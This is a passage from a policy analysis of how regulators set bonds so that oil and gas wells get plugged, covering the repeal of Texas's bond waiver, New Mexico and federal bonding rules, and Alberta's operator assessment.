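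The statute does not specify how many violations, or which ones, make a record unacceptable, so the state commission that licenses operators has to decide. The commission can take into account a company's size and how serious each violation was. But an operator cannot tell from the statute how close it is to losing the waiver, and officials may treat similar companies differently. Even then, a wrong refusal would cost a large company little, since the largest blanket bond in Kansas is $45,000.

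No one appears to have studied whether Kansas operators who used the option went on to plug their wells.

### The end of a well's life

A company has a reason to obey the rules while its wells are producing, because it will need a clean record again next year. It may no longer have that reason when the wells have to be plugged at the end, because it may not be operating the following year.

For the company with ten wells and savings, the waiver is worth $400 a year, while plugging the wells will cost $45,000 at the Texas average of $4,500 each. A clean record will save the company $4,000 if it has ten years of production left, $400 if it has one, and nothing once the last well runs dry. At that point, the company can save $45,000 by leaving the wells unplugged, and it would lose only a clean record it no longer needs.

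The company would still be breaking the law, and Texas can fine it and sue for the cost of plugging. But these threats don't deter a company that has already paid out its money to its owners. According to a review of 2001 and 2002 that Boomhower cites, the commission had imposed $5.2 million in penalties but collected only $1.7 million, mostly because the companies had closed and had no assets.

Waiving the bond is safer when a company keeps drilling new wells, since it could lose permits and future savings if it abandoned an old one. The waiver is least safe when a company has a few aging wells and no plans to replace them.

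A bond works differently because the money is committed before the company has to plug its wells. If the company has deposited $45,000 in cash, it can get the money back only by plugging the wells, so its incentive to plug them is strongest at the end. With a surety bond, the company may still walk away if it has nothing for the surety to recover, but the state gets paid. The surety therefore has a reason to anticipate this risk years earlier and ask for collateral. The Texas bonds were often too small to cover the full cost of plugging. Ten wells that cost $45,000 to plug, for example, needed a bond of only $25,000.

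Texas rules also let an operator keep a clean record while its unplugged wells accumulated. An operator was supposed to plug a well within a year after it stopped producing, but could get repeated one-year extensions as long as the well was not a pollution hazard and the operator complied with the other rules. For an operator without a bond, each extension cost $100, so 45 years of extensions cost no more than plugging the average well. In August 1999, Texas had about 97,800 idle wells. Of these, 59,800 had extensions and 12,300 had been idle for less than a year, so the commission considered nearly three-quarters of them compliant. An inspector could accurately record no violation at such a well even though the operator had not yet paid to plug it.

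By the time it did, the well often belonged to someone else. The Railroad Commission of Texas traced the ownership of 40 wells in the state's bays and found that they had changed hands six times on average, typically passing from major companies to small independent ones. Buyers seldom inspected a well before buying it, and the last owner often could not afford to plug it. Bay wells are exceptionally expensive to plug, at about $50,000 each, but similar sales are common on land.

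*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) studied sales of wells between operators, using data on hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas. About 8% of wells change operators in a typical year, and wells that earn little are the most likely to be sold, often to a smaller company. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged five years later than those that had not. The gap was widest when the buyer was small.

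Some of these sales may be innocent, because a small company with low costs can keep a poor well going for longer. Wells that small companies buy are indeed more likely to stay in production. But that does not explain why so many idle ones remain unplugged. The sellers may be passing the plugging bill to a company that will never pay it. If the buyer has a clean record, a waiver makes this easier, since the buyer doesn't have to find money for a bond.

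### Starting again with a new company

A record belongs to a company, and the company's owners can set up a new one. In Texas, the operator of a leaking bay well ignored the commission's notice to repair it. When the state started to plug the well, the operator tried to transfer its wells to someone else. It then tried to turn its sole proprietorship into a corporation, hoping for the protection of corporate law. The commission refused both requests, but only because the plugging had already begun.

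A new company with no record should not be treated as if it had a clean one. Texas required 48 months of compliance and Kansas requires 36, so an owner with a bad history could not get the waiver immediately by registering under a new name. In Texas, though, the new company could pay the 3% fee, which was a weak deterrent. An owner could also keep a spare company in good standing for a few years, or buy one.

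Regulators can respond by looking at the people behind the company. The Texas test did this for officers, directors and owners of more than 25%, so four equal partners could all escape it if they held no office.

Kansas goes further by refusing the waiver to any company with an officer or director closely tied to another operator that has outstanding orders or unpaid fines. Suppose Carter runs an oil company that abandons six wells, ignores an order to plug them and closes. If Carter then becomes a director of a new company, that company cannot use the $100 option until someone deals with the old order, even if its own record is clean.

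Carter could try to stay off the board and own the new company through relatives, but separate Kansas licensing rules cover this. To get or renew a license, a company that isn't registered with the federal securities regulator must satisfy the state that its officers, directors, partners, members and anyone who owns more than 5% of its stock comply with the oil and gas laws. It must also do so for their spouses, parents, siblings, children and in-laws.

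This must catch some innocent people. A well-run company could lose its license because the owner's brother-in-law has ignored an order. It also leaves gaps, since Carter could use a friend or a cousin. The officer rule covers only unresolved problems, so if Carter's old company had a long list of violations but paid every fine, Carter could start a new company with a clean record. That may be fair to someone who has put things right, but the new company's record then leaves out most of what the regulator knows about the person running it.

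Related companies are not unusual in this business. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* uses state records to link 1,175 of 10,489 Texas operators to at least one other operator through ownership. Most of them may have ordinary reasons, such as setting up a separate company for each group of investors. But a regulator that relies on records has to be able to trace these links, which is mostly unnecessary if it holds a bond for every well.

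### How Texas closed the option

Texas ended the waiver in stages. In 2001 the legislature passed Senate Bill 310, which extended the bond requirement to all operators. According to the Legislative Budget Board, which estimates the cost of Texas bills, the bill raised the good guy fee from $100 to $1,000 and the alternative fee from 3% to 12.5% of the bond. On a $25,000 bond, 12.5% is $3,125 a year, about what a surety might charge a risky client, so the fee was no longer a cheap alternative to a surety bond.

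The $1,000 fee also came with a new condition. An operator with a clean 48-month record could pay it only if the commission found that bonds were not obtainable at reasonable prices, according to the then-current law quoted in the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2020*, a 2003 proposal. The Texas Senate's *S.R. No. 1250*, which set out the final terms of the 2001 bill, provided for only bonds, letters of credit and cash starting September 1, 2004.

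The 2003 proposal would have removed the price condition and kept a percentage fee after 2004, but with no test of the operator's record. The waiver had already ended for most operators because the commission's new rules took effect in March 2002.

### What happened when bonds became compulsory

Boomhower (2019) used this change to measure the effects of bonds. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* compares Texas operators before and after the new rules, using state records of their licenses, bonds, production, violations and abandoned wells. Most of these companies were small. The smallest fifth each earned less than about $27,000 a year, and four-fifths earned less than about $1.05 million. In an earlier version of the study, Boomhower found that the smallest companies, which together produced 20% of the oil and gas, accounted for nearly all the orphan wells and 95% of the rule violations.

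Oil prices also changed between 2001 and 2003, so simply comparing those two years could mislead. Boomhower instead uses the timing of Texas license renewals. Each company renews once a year, on a date set by when it first applied, and had to post a bond at its first renewal after the rules took effect. A company with a March renewal therefore needed a bond eleven months before one with a February renewal, regardless of how well either was run. If bonds drive companies out, departures should jump in March 2002 and fall back a year later.

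They did. The increase was roughly 5 to 7 percentage points, according to the online appendix, and the effect was concentrated among small companies. In the table, years run from March to February, and companies are divided into five equal groups by size. The last two columns show how many orphan wells departing companies left per 100 leases.

| Size of company | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Orphan wells per 100 leases, before bonding | After bonding |
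|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 14.2 | 5.4 |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| All | 9.2% | 14.9% | 8.3 | 2.7 |

Across the state, the number of orphan wells left by departing companies fell from about 16 a month to about three, though for the two groups of bigger companies the drop is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Boomhower counted wells that were still unplugged in 2014. The state had had longer to plug the older ones, so the earlier numbers may be too low and the true improvement larger.

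Among the smallest 80% of companies, oil and gas production fell by about 5% when a company became bonded, compared with companies whose renewal had not yet come up. Renewing a license in other years had no measurable effect. Much of the lost production moved to other companies. In the year of the change, nearly 16% of the leases held by the smallest 60% of companies changed operators, compared with 9% in the surrounding years. Boomhower concludes that most of the production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

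Violations of water-protection rules also fell by about 24% per lease, with no clear change among large companies. Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, fell by about 69% per active drilling rig.

The evidence on departures is very strong. Departures jumped when the rules began and fell back twelve months later, as they had in 1991, when they rose from about 40 a month to over 100 for a year. Louisiana, which did not change its rules, had no such jump. The evidence on blowouts is weaker because they are rare and Boomhower could not reliably match them to individual companies, so he had to use statewide totals. He finds a 51% fall in blowouts when he compares Texas with Louisiana.

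Another difficulty is that he measures violations and blowouts from June 2001, when the law passed, but no company needed a bond under it until the following March. Some companies may have cleaned up early to get a better price from a surety. However, the bill also increased fees and penalties, according to the House Research Organization's *SB 310*, an analysis for Texas legislators, and higher penalties could reduce violations even without the bonds.

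Opponents had warned that bonding could close thousands of family businesses. About 5,300 companies were producing oil or gas in Texas in 2001, so an increase of 6 percentage points in departures means roughly 320 more companies leaving, which is still a lot of small businesses. Some may have been careful operators who could not raise collateral. Boomhower's model allows for this, since a surety's paperwork costs money even when the client is safe. But departures in 2003 fell below their old level, which suggests that some of the companies that left in 2002 would have left soon anyway. The companies that left were also more likely to have poor environmental records.

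### What the sureties contributed

After bonding became compulsory, a driller's safety record could still affect its costs, because a surety could consider it when setting the premium. About 97% of bonded operators used a surety bond or a letter of credit instead of their own cash. According to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, premiums depended on both a driller's ability to pay for environmental damage and its history of safe operation. On a $25,000 bond, a 15% rate costs $3,250 a year more than a 2% rate, a serious expense for a company that earns $27,000.

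It is not known how much of the improvement came from this pricing. Boomhower's bond data include the type and size of each bond but not the premium, and the price ranges he gives come from other studies of the bond market. Those ranges reflect poor safety and weak finances together, and Boyd thought that sureties look mainly at the risk of bankruptcy. Even a surety that ignored safety records would have driven out companies with no money, which were the most likely to abandon their wells. The study therefore measures the effect of making everyone post a bond, without isolating the effect of charging careless operators more. The evidence on risk-based insurance premiums addresses that effect more directly.

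It is still good evidence against the waiver. For ten years, Texas had checked the records of most of its operators and found them acceptable, yet small companies were leaving about nine orphan wells for every 100 leases when they closed. After bonds became compulsory, that fell to about three. The comparison would be stronger if it separated companies that had used the $100 option from those that had paid the 3% fee, because some of the orphan wells must have come from operators with bad records. But the waiver covered three-quarters of renewals, so the other operators are unlikely to have caused the whole problem. This evidence does not count against using an operator's record in addition to a bond, as regulators do when they require larger bonds from operators with violations.

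Bonds have not solved the problem in Texas either. In the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*, Virginia Palacios of the advocacy group Commission Shift warns that taxpayers will have to pay to plug wells after a wave of bankruptcies during the pandemic. Texas based bond amounts on the number of wells rather than the cost of plugging them. Under the 1991 schedule, a company with 1,000 wells needed a $250,000 blanket bond, or $250 a well, when the average well cost $4,500 to plug. Plugging a well in the United States now typically costs $20,000 to $180,000.

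## New Mexico and federal land: higher bonds for operators with violations

Unlike Texas, whose waiver let a clean record replace a bond, New Mexico requires every oil and gas company on its state lands to post a minimum bond, and can ask for more if the company has a bad record. If the state misjudges a company, it still has the minimum to draw on.

### The State Land Office rule

The New Mexico State Land Office manages mineral rights under more than 9 million acres, much of it held in trust for public schools. In September 2026 it raised the minimum bond for oil and gas companies on this land to $150,000. Companies had posted $10,000 to $25,000, sometimes to cover hundreds of wells. According to KANW's *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements*, the office can now demand more than the minimum from a company that has repeatedly failed to address spills or other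 violations.

A company that cleans up its spill should not trigger the increase. This makes the test more relevant to a bond than a simple count of violations, because a company that leaves a spill on the ground is already failing a clean-up obligation.

The New Mexico State Land Office seems to have changed its emphasis during the year. When it announced the proposal in April, it described increased coverage for land at higher risk of environmental damage. Under a test based on land, a careful company drilling beside a river would post a larger bond than a careless one drilling in the desert.

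The elected commissioner who runs the New Mexico State Land Office could already raise one company's bond under the office's *Relating to Oil and Gas Leases* (2016). The commissioner set the amount, and the standard sums applied unless the commissioner found them inadequate "in a given case". The 2016 rule set no maximum bond and did not define inadequacy. KANW's account of the new rule gives a reason for an increase but no maximum or appeal procedure.

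The increase matters because the minimum bond is still low. The office says that plugging an abandoned well usually costs at least $100,000, and KRWG's *Despite new rules, New Mexico's orphaned oil and gas wells multiply* (2026) puts the state's current average at about $250,000. On a lease with five wells, a $150,000 bond would cover 12% to 30% of the plugging cost.

The office can also sue. Since 2020, it has made companies plug over 840 abandoned wells and filed more than 40 lawsuits through its enforcement program. One suit produced a $7.5 million judgment, according to a presentation by the New Mexico State Land Office. But the office can collect only what a company is able to pay. *New Mexico Demands Higher Oil Well Bonding* (Hedden, 2026) reports that taxpayers have paid to plug about 1,000 wells in New Mexico over the past 20 years.

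Two industry groups, the New Mexico Oil and Gas Association and the Independent Petroleum Association of New Mexico, argue that the office has no authority to impose the rule. The office expected them to sue, so on the day the rule took effect it asked a state court in Santa Fe to declare that the office may raise the minimums. State law lets the commissioner issue leases on whatever terms serve the state's best interests, as the Western Environmental Law Center (2020) pointed out in comments on an earlier rule. The court does not appear to have ruled by mid-November 2026. Even if the office wins, companies might still be able to challenge individual increases.

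### Bonds based on the condition of the wells

New Mexico's Oil Conservation Commission approved its own changes to the state's oil and gas well rules on July 1, 2026. The new rules base the extra security on the condition of a company's wells instead of its violations. According to the National Law Review, companies must provide up to $150,000 for each inactive or marginal (low-producing) well, and companies with a high share of such wells must post single-well bonds of $150,000. *New Mexico commission approves updated oil and gas cleanup rules* (Bowling, 2026) puts the threshold for a high share at 20%. The rules also restrict purchases of aging wells by financially unstable companies.

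Under these rules, a company with an excellent compliance record can still have to post a larger bond. This is reasonable because an idle well brings in no money to pay for plugging it, and idle wells in Texas were often legal. However, a company with many spills but few idle wells may owe nothing extra. New Mexico had about 3,300 inactive wells in August 2026, after the number quadrupled between 2016 and 2025.

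The threshold also gives companies a way to reduce what they owe. A company with 50 wells, 12 of them (24%) inactive, could plug three of the inactive wells. It would then have nine inactive wells out of 47, or 19%, and the extra requirement would end, according to the New Mexico Oil Conservation Commission's *Statement of Reasons* (2026). The commission also changed the wording so that a company would not have to post overlapping $150,000 bonds on the same well, because it wanted the total to be close to the cost of plugging that well.

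### Federal land

The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which leases federal land for drilling, requires a minimum bond and can ask individual companies for more. It set the old minimums in 1951 and 1960, at $10,000 for one lease and $25,000 for all of a company's leases in a state. In 2024 it raised them to $150,000 and $500,000. *BLM Final Onshore Oil and Gas Leasing Rule Bonding Fact sheet* (2024) cites a Government Accountability Office audit that found 84% of the bonds it reviewed would not cover the cost of restoring the land.

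Many companies may never have to post the higher statewide amount. Those with older bonds had until June 22, 2026, but the Bureau of Land Management's *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds* gave them another year. On the day of the original deadline, the Interior Department proposed returning the statewide minimum to $25,000, according to World Oil's *DOI targets Biden-era oil and gas bonding rule in new proposal* (2026).

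Federal regulations let a BLM officer raise any bond if the operator poses a risk. The reasons they list include a history of violations, unpaid royalties, and a bond smaller than the estimated cost of plugging the wells and restoring the land. The increase cannot exceed that estimated cost plus the unpaid royalties and any money still owed for past violations.

BLM defends its proposal by citing its power to require higher bonds. It told Utah Public Radio, for *Lower oil and gas bonds on federal land could cost taxpayers billions*, that it would do so when necessary. Oil companies and environmental activists agree that BLM can raise bonds for poor operators after reviewing whether their existing bonds are adequate.

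No one appears to have published a count of how often BLM has raised a bond because of violations. The audit suggests that BLM has underused its wider power to raise any bond that is too small, since 84% of the bonds reviewed were too small. This is only indirect evidence about violations, because many of those bonds may have belonged to companies with good records. But if BLM often fails to correct a shortfall it can measure, it may not do better when it has to judge a company's conduct.

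If the minimum falls to $25,000, the public will depend much more on BLM's power to require larger bonds. Cleaning up an abandoned well costs about $71,000 on average, according to a BLM estimate cited by a conservation group. At that average, a company that abandoned 20 wells would leave a bill of $1.42 million. A $500,000 bond would cover 35% of it, and a $25,000 bond less than 2%. BLM would have to identify a failing company and collect a larger bond while the company could still get one.

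A company may also avoid the increase by transferring its wells to another company. David Jenkins, who runs the advocacy group Conservatives for Responsible Stewardship, told Utah Public Radio that small operators can transfer a dry well to a shell company and let the shell go bankrupt. A new shell has no violations, so BLM would have to examine its finances or owners to justify a larger bond. A substantial minimum bond would provide some money for cleanup even if BLM missed the shell's connection to the original operator.

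### Who pays when everyone posts the same bond

The main argument for requiring larger bonds from careless operators is that a uniform bond shifts their costs to others. If the bond is small, taxpayers or an industry fund must pay whatever it doesn't cover. A bond large enough to cover everyone's full costs forces careful companies to tie up money against a risk that comes mostly from others.

Suppose 100 companies each have wells that would cost $300,000 to plug. Ninety are careful and each have a 2% chance of abandoning their wells, while ten are careless and each have a 30% chance. The table compares four rules. In the third row, the regulator uses a record that identifies six of the careless companies and wrongly flags nine careful ones.

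| Rule | Total security | Expected loss to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone posts $150,000 | $15 million | $720,000 |
| The ten careless companies post $300,000, the rest $150,000 | $16.5 million | $270,000 |
| The 15 flagged companies post $300,000, the rest $150,000 | $17.25 million | $423,000 |
| Everyone posts $300,000 | $30 million | Nothing |

Even the imperfect record is useful. With it, $2.25 million of extra security reduces the expected loss by $297,000, or about $132,000 per million, compared with $48,000 per million from doubling everyone's bond. If the record were no better than chance, requiring larger bonds from the flagged companies would also save only $48,000 per million on average, and would be unfair to them. The argument therefore depends on whether violations predict abandonment. Nobody has adequately tested this offshore, and the New Mexico rule does not establish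 it.

The risk may be concentrated in a few operators. Industry opponents of the commission's rules argued that ten of New Mexico's roughly 500 operators account for 75% of its orphan wells, and that the rest should not be burdened. The same figure is also a reason to require higher bonds from companies that resemble those ten, though regulators would have to identify them before they failed.

From July 2027, New Mexico will also put between 50% and 100% of one tax on oil and gas production into its clean-up fund, up from just under 20%, according to the New Mexico State Land Office (2026). Trey Cowan, an analyst at the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, suggested to KRWG that companies should have to take over one orphan well each time they apply to drill a new one. Either method would help pay for cleaning up existing orphan wells, but companies still in business would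 be paying for wells left by companies that no longer operate.

### Objections that good drafting can meet

Unlike a fine, a cash bond is returned to the company if it does the clean-up, though a company that has already paid a fine for a spill may see a larger bond as a second punishment. If the company uses a surety bond instead, it never recovers the premium. An extra $150,000 of surety bond would cost $3,000 a year at a 2% rate and $22,500 at 15%.

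The regulator can keep the increase from becoming a penalty by tying it to an actual cost. If a neglected spill would cost $80,000 to clean up, an extra $80,000 of bond secures a debt the company already has. An extra $500,000 would be hard to justify on that basis unless the company's other wells were also poorly covered. The federal limit and the commission's ban on overlapping bonds help prevent excessive demands. The increase should also end once the company has fixed the problem and gone a fixed period without another violation.

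Selling wells creates another difficulty, because the buyer may take over problems that the seller caused. A good company might refuse to buy neglected wells if their violations would count against it, and the wells would then stay with the company that neglected them. But if a sale cleared the violations, sellers and buyers could use sales to avoid the larger bond.

Bonding rules should separate the condition of the site from the conduct of the company. Whoever owns a lease with an uncleaned spill should post a bond large enough to clean it up, and a buyer can factor that cost into the price. The spill should count against the buyer's record only if the buyer fails to deal with it within a reasonable period. The violation should stay on the seller's record, so that it counts if the seller leases elsewhere.

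Companies may also fear that officials will use their discretion unfairly. The commissioner who issued New Mexico's rule, Stephanie Garcia Richard, was running for lieutenant governor at the time, and another commissioner could apply it differently. The rule would be easier to defend if the office published which violations count, for how long, and how much each can add to the bond. A company should receive written reasons and a chance to correct mistakes, and should be able to appeal to someone outside the office. It should have to post the extra money during the appeal and get it back if it wins. Otherwise, a failing company could appeal to delay payment until it had nothing left.

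Clear criteria would also make it harder for officials to do nothing. At a hearing in May, an industry lawyer suggested that regulators had failed for many years to recognize and curb violations. The office's general counsel agreed that its past leaders "bear a responsibility for their own shortcomings", according to KANW's *New Mexico State Land Office holds hearings* (2026). If officials tolerated a problem for years, it would be fair to give the company time to fix it before raising the bond, but not to ignore the problem indefinitely.

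An automatic test like the commission's 20% threshold leads to fewer disputes, but companies can plan around it. A company just above the limit could buy a few producing wells to lower its percentage without plugging any. Officials therefore need some discretion for unusual cases, and no wording will prevent every dispute about how they use it.

### Objections that remain

Small companies usually pay more for the same bond. In April, *New Mexico Regulatory Alert* (2026), from AAPL, a trade association for people who negotiate oil leases, relayed a warning from the state's independent producers. They said the Land Office proposal would raise security on all 5,700 state leases to $150,000 each and force responsible companies to choose between posting millions of dollars and plugging wells that were still profitable. At that rate, the total would be $855 million.

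That objection applies mainly to the high minimum, which careful companies have to post too. A lower minimum with larger increases for bad records would burden careful small companies less, but it would also protect the public less when a company had a problem that didn't show in its record. Boomhower found that small companies left behind far fewer orphan wells after Texas made bonds compulsory, which suggests that some of the burden is worthwhile.

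But even when safety records are accurate, a careful company can pay more for its bond than a careless one, because sureties charge mainly for the risk of bankruptcy. Suppose a careful company with weak finances has to post $150,000 at 15% a year, and a careless one with strong finances has to post $300,000 at 1%. The careful company pays $22,500 a year and the careless one pays $3,000. The regulator could let small companies build up their security in installments, but the public would be exposed until they finished.

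New companies have no compliance record, so if they post only the minimum bond, careless owners have a reason to start new ones. An owner who pays 10% a year on an extra $150,000 of bond would save $15,000 annually by moving the leases to a new company. Requiring larger bonds from new companies would raise costs for honest newcomers because of other owners' misconduct.

A sensible compromise would be to set newcomers' bonds somewhat above the minimum and reduce them after several years without violations. When a newcomer applies for a lease or takes one over, the regulator should also check its owners' histories, as Kansas does. The Land Office's 2016 rule required the commissioner to approve lease transfers, which gave the office a chance to check owners. But an owner new to the industry has no history to check, so an honest newcomer would still pay more than its own conduct justified.

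A company's record also depends on how often inspectors visit. Capital & Main's *EPA Oil and Gas Enforcement Drops in New Mexico Under Trump* (2026) reports that the EPA's enforcement database for the state had 26 entries about oil and gas companies for 2021 and 24 for 2022, but ten for 2025 and eight for 2026 up to November 4. The entries include inspection reports and requests for information, so they are not a count of violations. The EPA denies that its enforcement has declined and says that New Mexico takes the lead on air pollution in the state. But a company's record could look better in 2026 than in 2021 just because the EPA checked less often.

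Counting violations per inspection would adjust for companies that are inspected less often, but it gives no rate for a company that is never inspected. The Land Office has used satellite images to look for spills, so it depends less on visits. Its proposal also required companies to report their spills and inactive wells every year. Those reports could raise a company's bond, which gives the company a reason to leave things out, so the office should raise the bond more for a hidden spill than for a reported one.

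## Alberta wells and Queensland mines: scoring the whole operator

The New Mexico State Land Office can raise a company's bond because of a particular failure, such as a neglected spill. Alberta in Canada and Queensland in Australia judge the operator as a whole. Alberta combines accounts, inspections, spills and clean-up work in one assessment of each oil and gas company, while Queensland sorts mining companies into risk categories. Both replaced simpler systems that had left the public exposed to clean-up costs. BOEM, by contrast, replaced its five criteria for offshore operators with credit ratings and reserves. In Alberta and Queensland too, an operator's finances now affect the security it must provide much more than its compliance record does.

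### Alberta's old rating

Until recently, the Alberta Energy Regulator (AER) relied on a liability management rating, which divided a company's deemed assets by its deemed liabilities. Deemed assets were roughly three years of income from the company's oil and gas, calculated with an industry-average profit per barrel. Deemed liabilities were the cost of plugging its wells and restoring its land, estimated from average costs. A company whose ratio fell below 1 had to deposit the difference.

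Suppose a company produces 200,000 barrels a year and the industry average profit is C$20 a barrel. Its deemed assets, three years of production at that average, are C$12 million. If its deemed liabilities are C$10 million, its ratio is 1.2 and it deposits nothing. But its own wells are old and earn C$8 a barrel, so three years of production will bring in only C$4.8 million. The rating ignores this lower profit and the C$6 million the company owes a bank, so the company passes even though it is already in serious trouble.

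The other half of the ratio was unreliable too. The legal scholars Yewchuk, Fluker and Olszynski point out that in May 2024 the Alberta Energy Regulator (AER) was still using average clean-up costs last updated in 2015. The AER conceded in its *Holistic Assessment* that the rating did not accurately measure whether a company could meet its obligations. It first stopped using the rating for license transfers, then ended its use for every purpose through its *Directive Updates Related to Liability Management Framework* (2025).

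Sequoia Resources went bankrupt in 2018, while the old rating was in use. According to Yewchuk, in the year to March 2026 its sites were still passing to the Orphan Well Association, the industry-funded body that cleans up after insolvent companies.

### What the new assessment measures

The Alberta Energy Regulator introduced the replacement, the Licensee Capability Assessment, in December 2021 under rules called Directive 088. It has six factors. The regulator's *Manual 023* (2022) gives the following measures and weights for oil and gas producers.

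| Factor | Measures, with their weight within the factor |
|---|---|
| Financial health | Profit margin (30%), current assets against current debts (30%), ability to pay interest (20%), debt against equity (10%), cash flow against debt (10%) |
| Size of the clean-up bill | Low below C$25 million, high above C$150 million |
| Remaining life of the resources | Production trend (25%), share of wells inactive (25%), share of active wells producing very little (25%), share of facilities inactive (15%), crossover timeline (10%) |
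| Operations | Inactive wells that break the rules on safe suspension (25%), pipeline incidents (25%), spills and releases (25%), failed high-risk inspections (15%), late responses to failed inspections (10%) |
| Closure | Clean-up spending (20%), growth of the bill for inactive sites (20%), pace of plugging wells, removing equipment and restoring land (60%) |
| Administration | Unpaid orphan levy, unpaid regulatory levy, wells left on expired mineral leases (one-third each) |

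The crossover timeline is the time until a company's clean-up bill exceeds the income left in its reserves. If a company has C$30 million of income left in its reserves, uses up C$5 million of it a year and faces a clean-up bill of C$15 million, it will reach the crossover in three years. This is a better warning than the old ratio because it shows when the company will have too little left in its reserves to pay for the clean-up.

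The Alberta Energy Regulator has revised Manual 023 several times since 2022. Its *Revised Editions of Directive 088 and Manual 023* (2025) announced new weights for companies that run pipelines, process gas or handle waste, but mentioned no change for producers.

Compliance affects a company's assessment mostly through the operations factor. The AER uses rates, such as spills per active site or pipeline incidents per ten kilometers, and averages most of them over three years. It then ranks each company against others of similar size with similar products. The best quarter of each group falls into tier 1, the worst quarter into tier 3, and the rest into tier 2. Using rates and comparing similar companies addresses much of BOEM's complaint that the number of violations depends mainly on a company's size.

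But ranking companies always puts a quarter of each group in tier 3, even if every company in it is safe, and no company's tier changes if they all become careless together. The regulator would have to look at the underlying rates to notice the decline.

Combining the measures can also hide a serious problem. Suppose a producer has the worst inspection results in its group, at the zero percentile, but is at the 60th on the other four operations measures. Its weighted score is 51, close to the middle. For companies that process gas or handle waste, inspections counted for 70% in 2022, so the same results would have produced a score of 18.

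The choice of measure matters as much as its weight. In 2022, the Alberta Energy Regulator (AER) divided the number of letters it sent a company about wells on expired leases by the company's number of inactive wells. Ten letters gave a rate of 10% for a company with 100 inactive wells but 5% for one with 200, so a company could improve its rate by leaving more wells idle. The AER's *Revised Edition of Manual 023* (2026) bases the measure on the wells a company still has not plugged 12 months after receiving a notice, which is fairer because it counts a failure to act.

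The published method gives no weights for combining the six factors. Officials read them as a profile alongside complaints, audits and other information, for a total of more than 40 factors. A company with good finances but a poor closure record will get pressure to plug wells, while one with high debts, a large clean-up bill and little oil left will get priority for supervision. The law firm Cassels expected this broader judgment to be slower and less predictable than the old ratio.

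It is also hard for outsiders to check, because the AER shows companies their own results and rank but otherwise keeps the results and the financial information behind them confidential. According to the manual, the AER chose the financial ratios because they distinguish healthy companies from distressed ones, but the manual includes no failure rates for companies that scored well or badly. If the AER published these figures without company names, researchers could test whether spills and failed inspections predict insolvency after accounting for companies' finances, a question BOEM also left open offshore.

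### How the score leads to a demand for money

A poor assessment can lead the AER to supervise a company more closely, restrict a transfer of wells or ask for security. Supervision may escalate from advice to an order to stop operating.

For a transfer, the AER assesses the buyer and the seller as they are now and as they would be afterward. It can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions such as a security deposit or a commitment to improve compliance. Past violations, repeated transfers between related companies and a lack of history can lead to closer scrutiny.

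In the 2022 manual, the suggested amount of security depended on the level of financial distress and the crossover timeline after the sale. It ranged from 26% to 100% of the estimated clean-up cost of the wells and other sites in the transfer. Two buyers with the same finances and crossover timeline would get the same suggested range, even if one had three times as many spills. Officials could still ask for a different amount.

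The Alberta Energy Regulator's *Directive 088* (2023) treated security in much the same way. It told officials to focus on financial health, clean-up costs, the remaining life of the resources and the closure record, leaving out operations and administration. The regulator's *Directive 068* (2026), which now governs security deposits, refers to the whole assessment and does not repeat that list. Compliance can therefore influence the decision, but no published formula converts the number of spills into a dollar amount. A company must also comply with the regulator's requirements before it can get surplus security back.

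There is a good case for this division because a spill record can help the AER decide which operators to inspect even if it does not predict bankruptcy.

Alberta ties security directly to the clean-up record. Each year the AER gives companies with inactive sites a quota, the minimum they must spend on plugging and restoring those sites. If a company with a quota of C$500,000 spends only C$300,000, it must deposit the remaining C$200,000. This requirement is easier to defend than one based on spills, because the company has already failed to do part of the work that the security is for. For companies whose quotas average C$200,000 or less, the AER assesses spending over three years, so one bad year need not count against them.

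The Alberta Energy Regulator (2026) reports that 80% of companies met their quotas in 2025, and that total spending was C$912 million against a total quota of C$750 million. Some of the companies that miss their quotas do not pay the security deposit either. The Alberta Energy Regulator (2026) also lists 16 active companies that missed their quotas in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Together they owe about C$3.8 million in security, 90% of it from three companies. Several of the others owe less than C$10,000, which suggests that a company may ignore even a small demand if it expects no worse consequence.

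### An unreliable estimate of the bill

A percentage of the clean-up cost is only as accurate as the cost estimate. The official estimate for Alberta's conventional oil and gas wells and facilities is C$36.6 billion. Yewchuk and Fluker call this inaccurately low because the AER has not updated the cost of restoring land, despite acknowledging that its figures are too low. The Pembina Institute, an environmental think tank, reports in *Unpaid Bills* (2026) that Alberta's auditor general also found the estimate too low. Including pipelines raises it to C$60 billion, and estimates of the true cost in internal AER documents run as high as C$88 billion.

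If C$88 billion is right and the error is spread evenly, a deposit of 26% of the official estimate would cover about 11% of the real cost. The error also makes the crossover look further away than it is, so it can lower the deposit percentage as well as the estimate it is applied to. The AER has proposed new cost estimates that would cover pipelines for the first time. Correcting the official estimates would probably improve the security system more than adding another measure of compliance.

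In March 2026, the Orphan Well Association had about 4,200 wells to plug. The next month it received the sites of Long Run Exploration, with 2,980 wells by its own count and 4,031 by the AER's. The Narwhal reports that the association's estimated bill rose by nearly 50% in a year to C$1.66 billion, of which Long Run's sites account for about C$500 million. The association could soon receive equipment that would cost another C$844 million to clean up, according to the Pembina Institute's *All Alberta taxpayers bear the cost*.

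Other oil and gas companies pay for this through a levy of C$154.56 million in 2026–27. At that rate, clearing the current orphan sites would take nearly eleven years, even if no more companies failed and costs did not rise. Long Run's share alone would use up more than three years of the levy.

### Who is paid first

When an oil company goes bankrupt, its lenders would like to sell the good wells, keep the money and leave the old wells to the public. The trustee for Redwater Energy, a small Alberta producer, tried to do this. In 2019 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that Redwater's estate had to meet its clean-up obligations before paying creditors, including the bank that had made it a secured loan.

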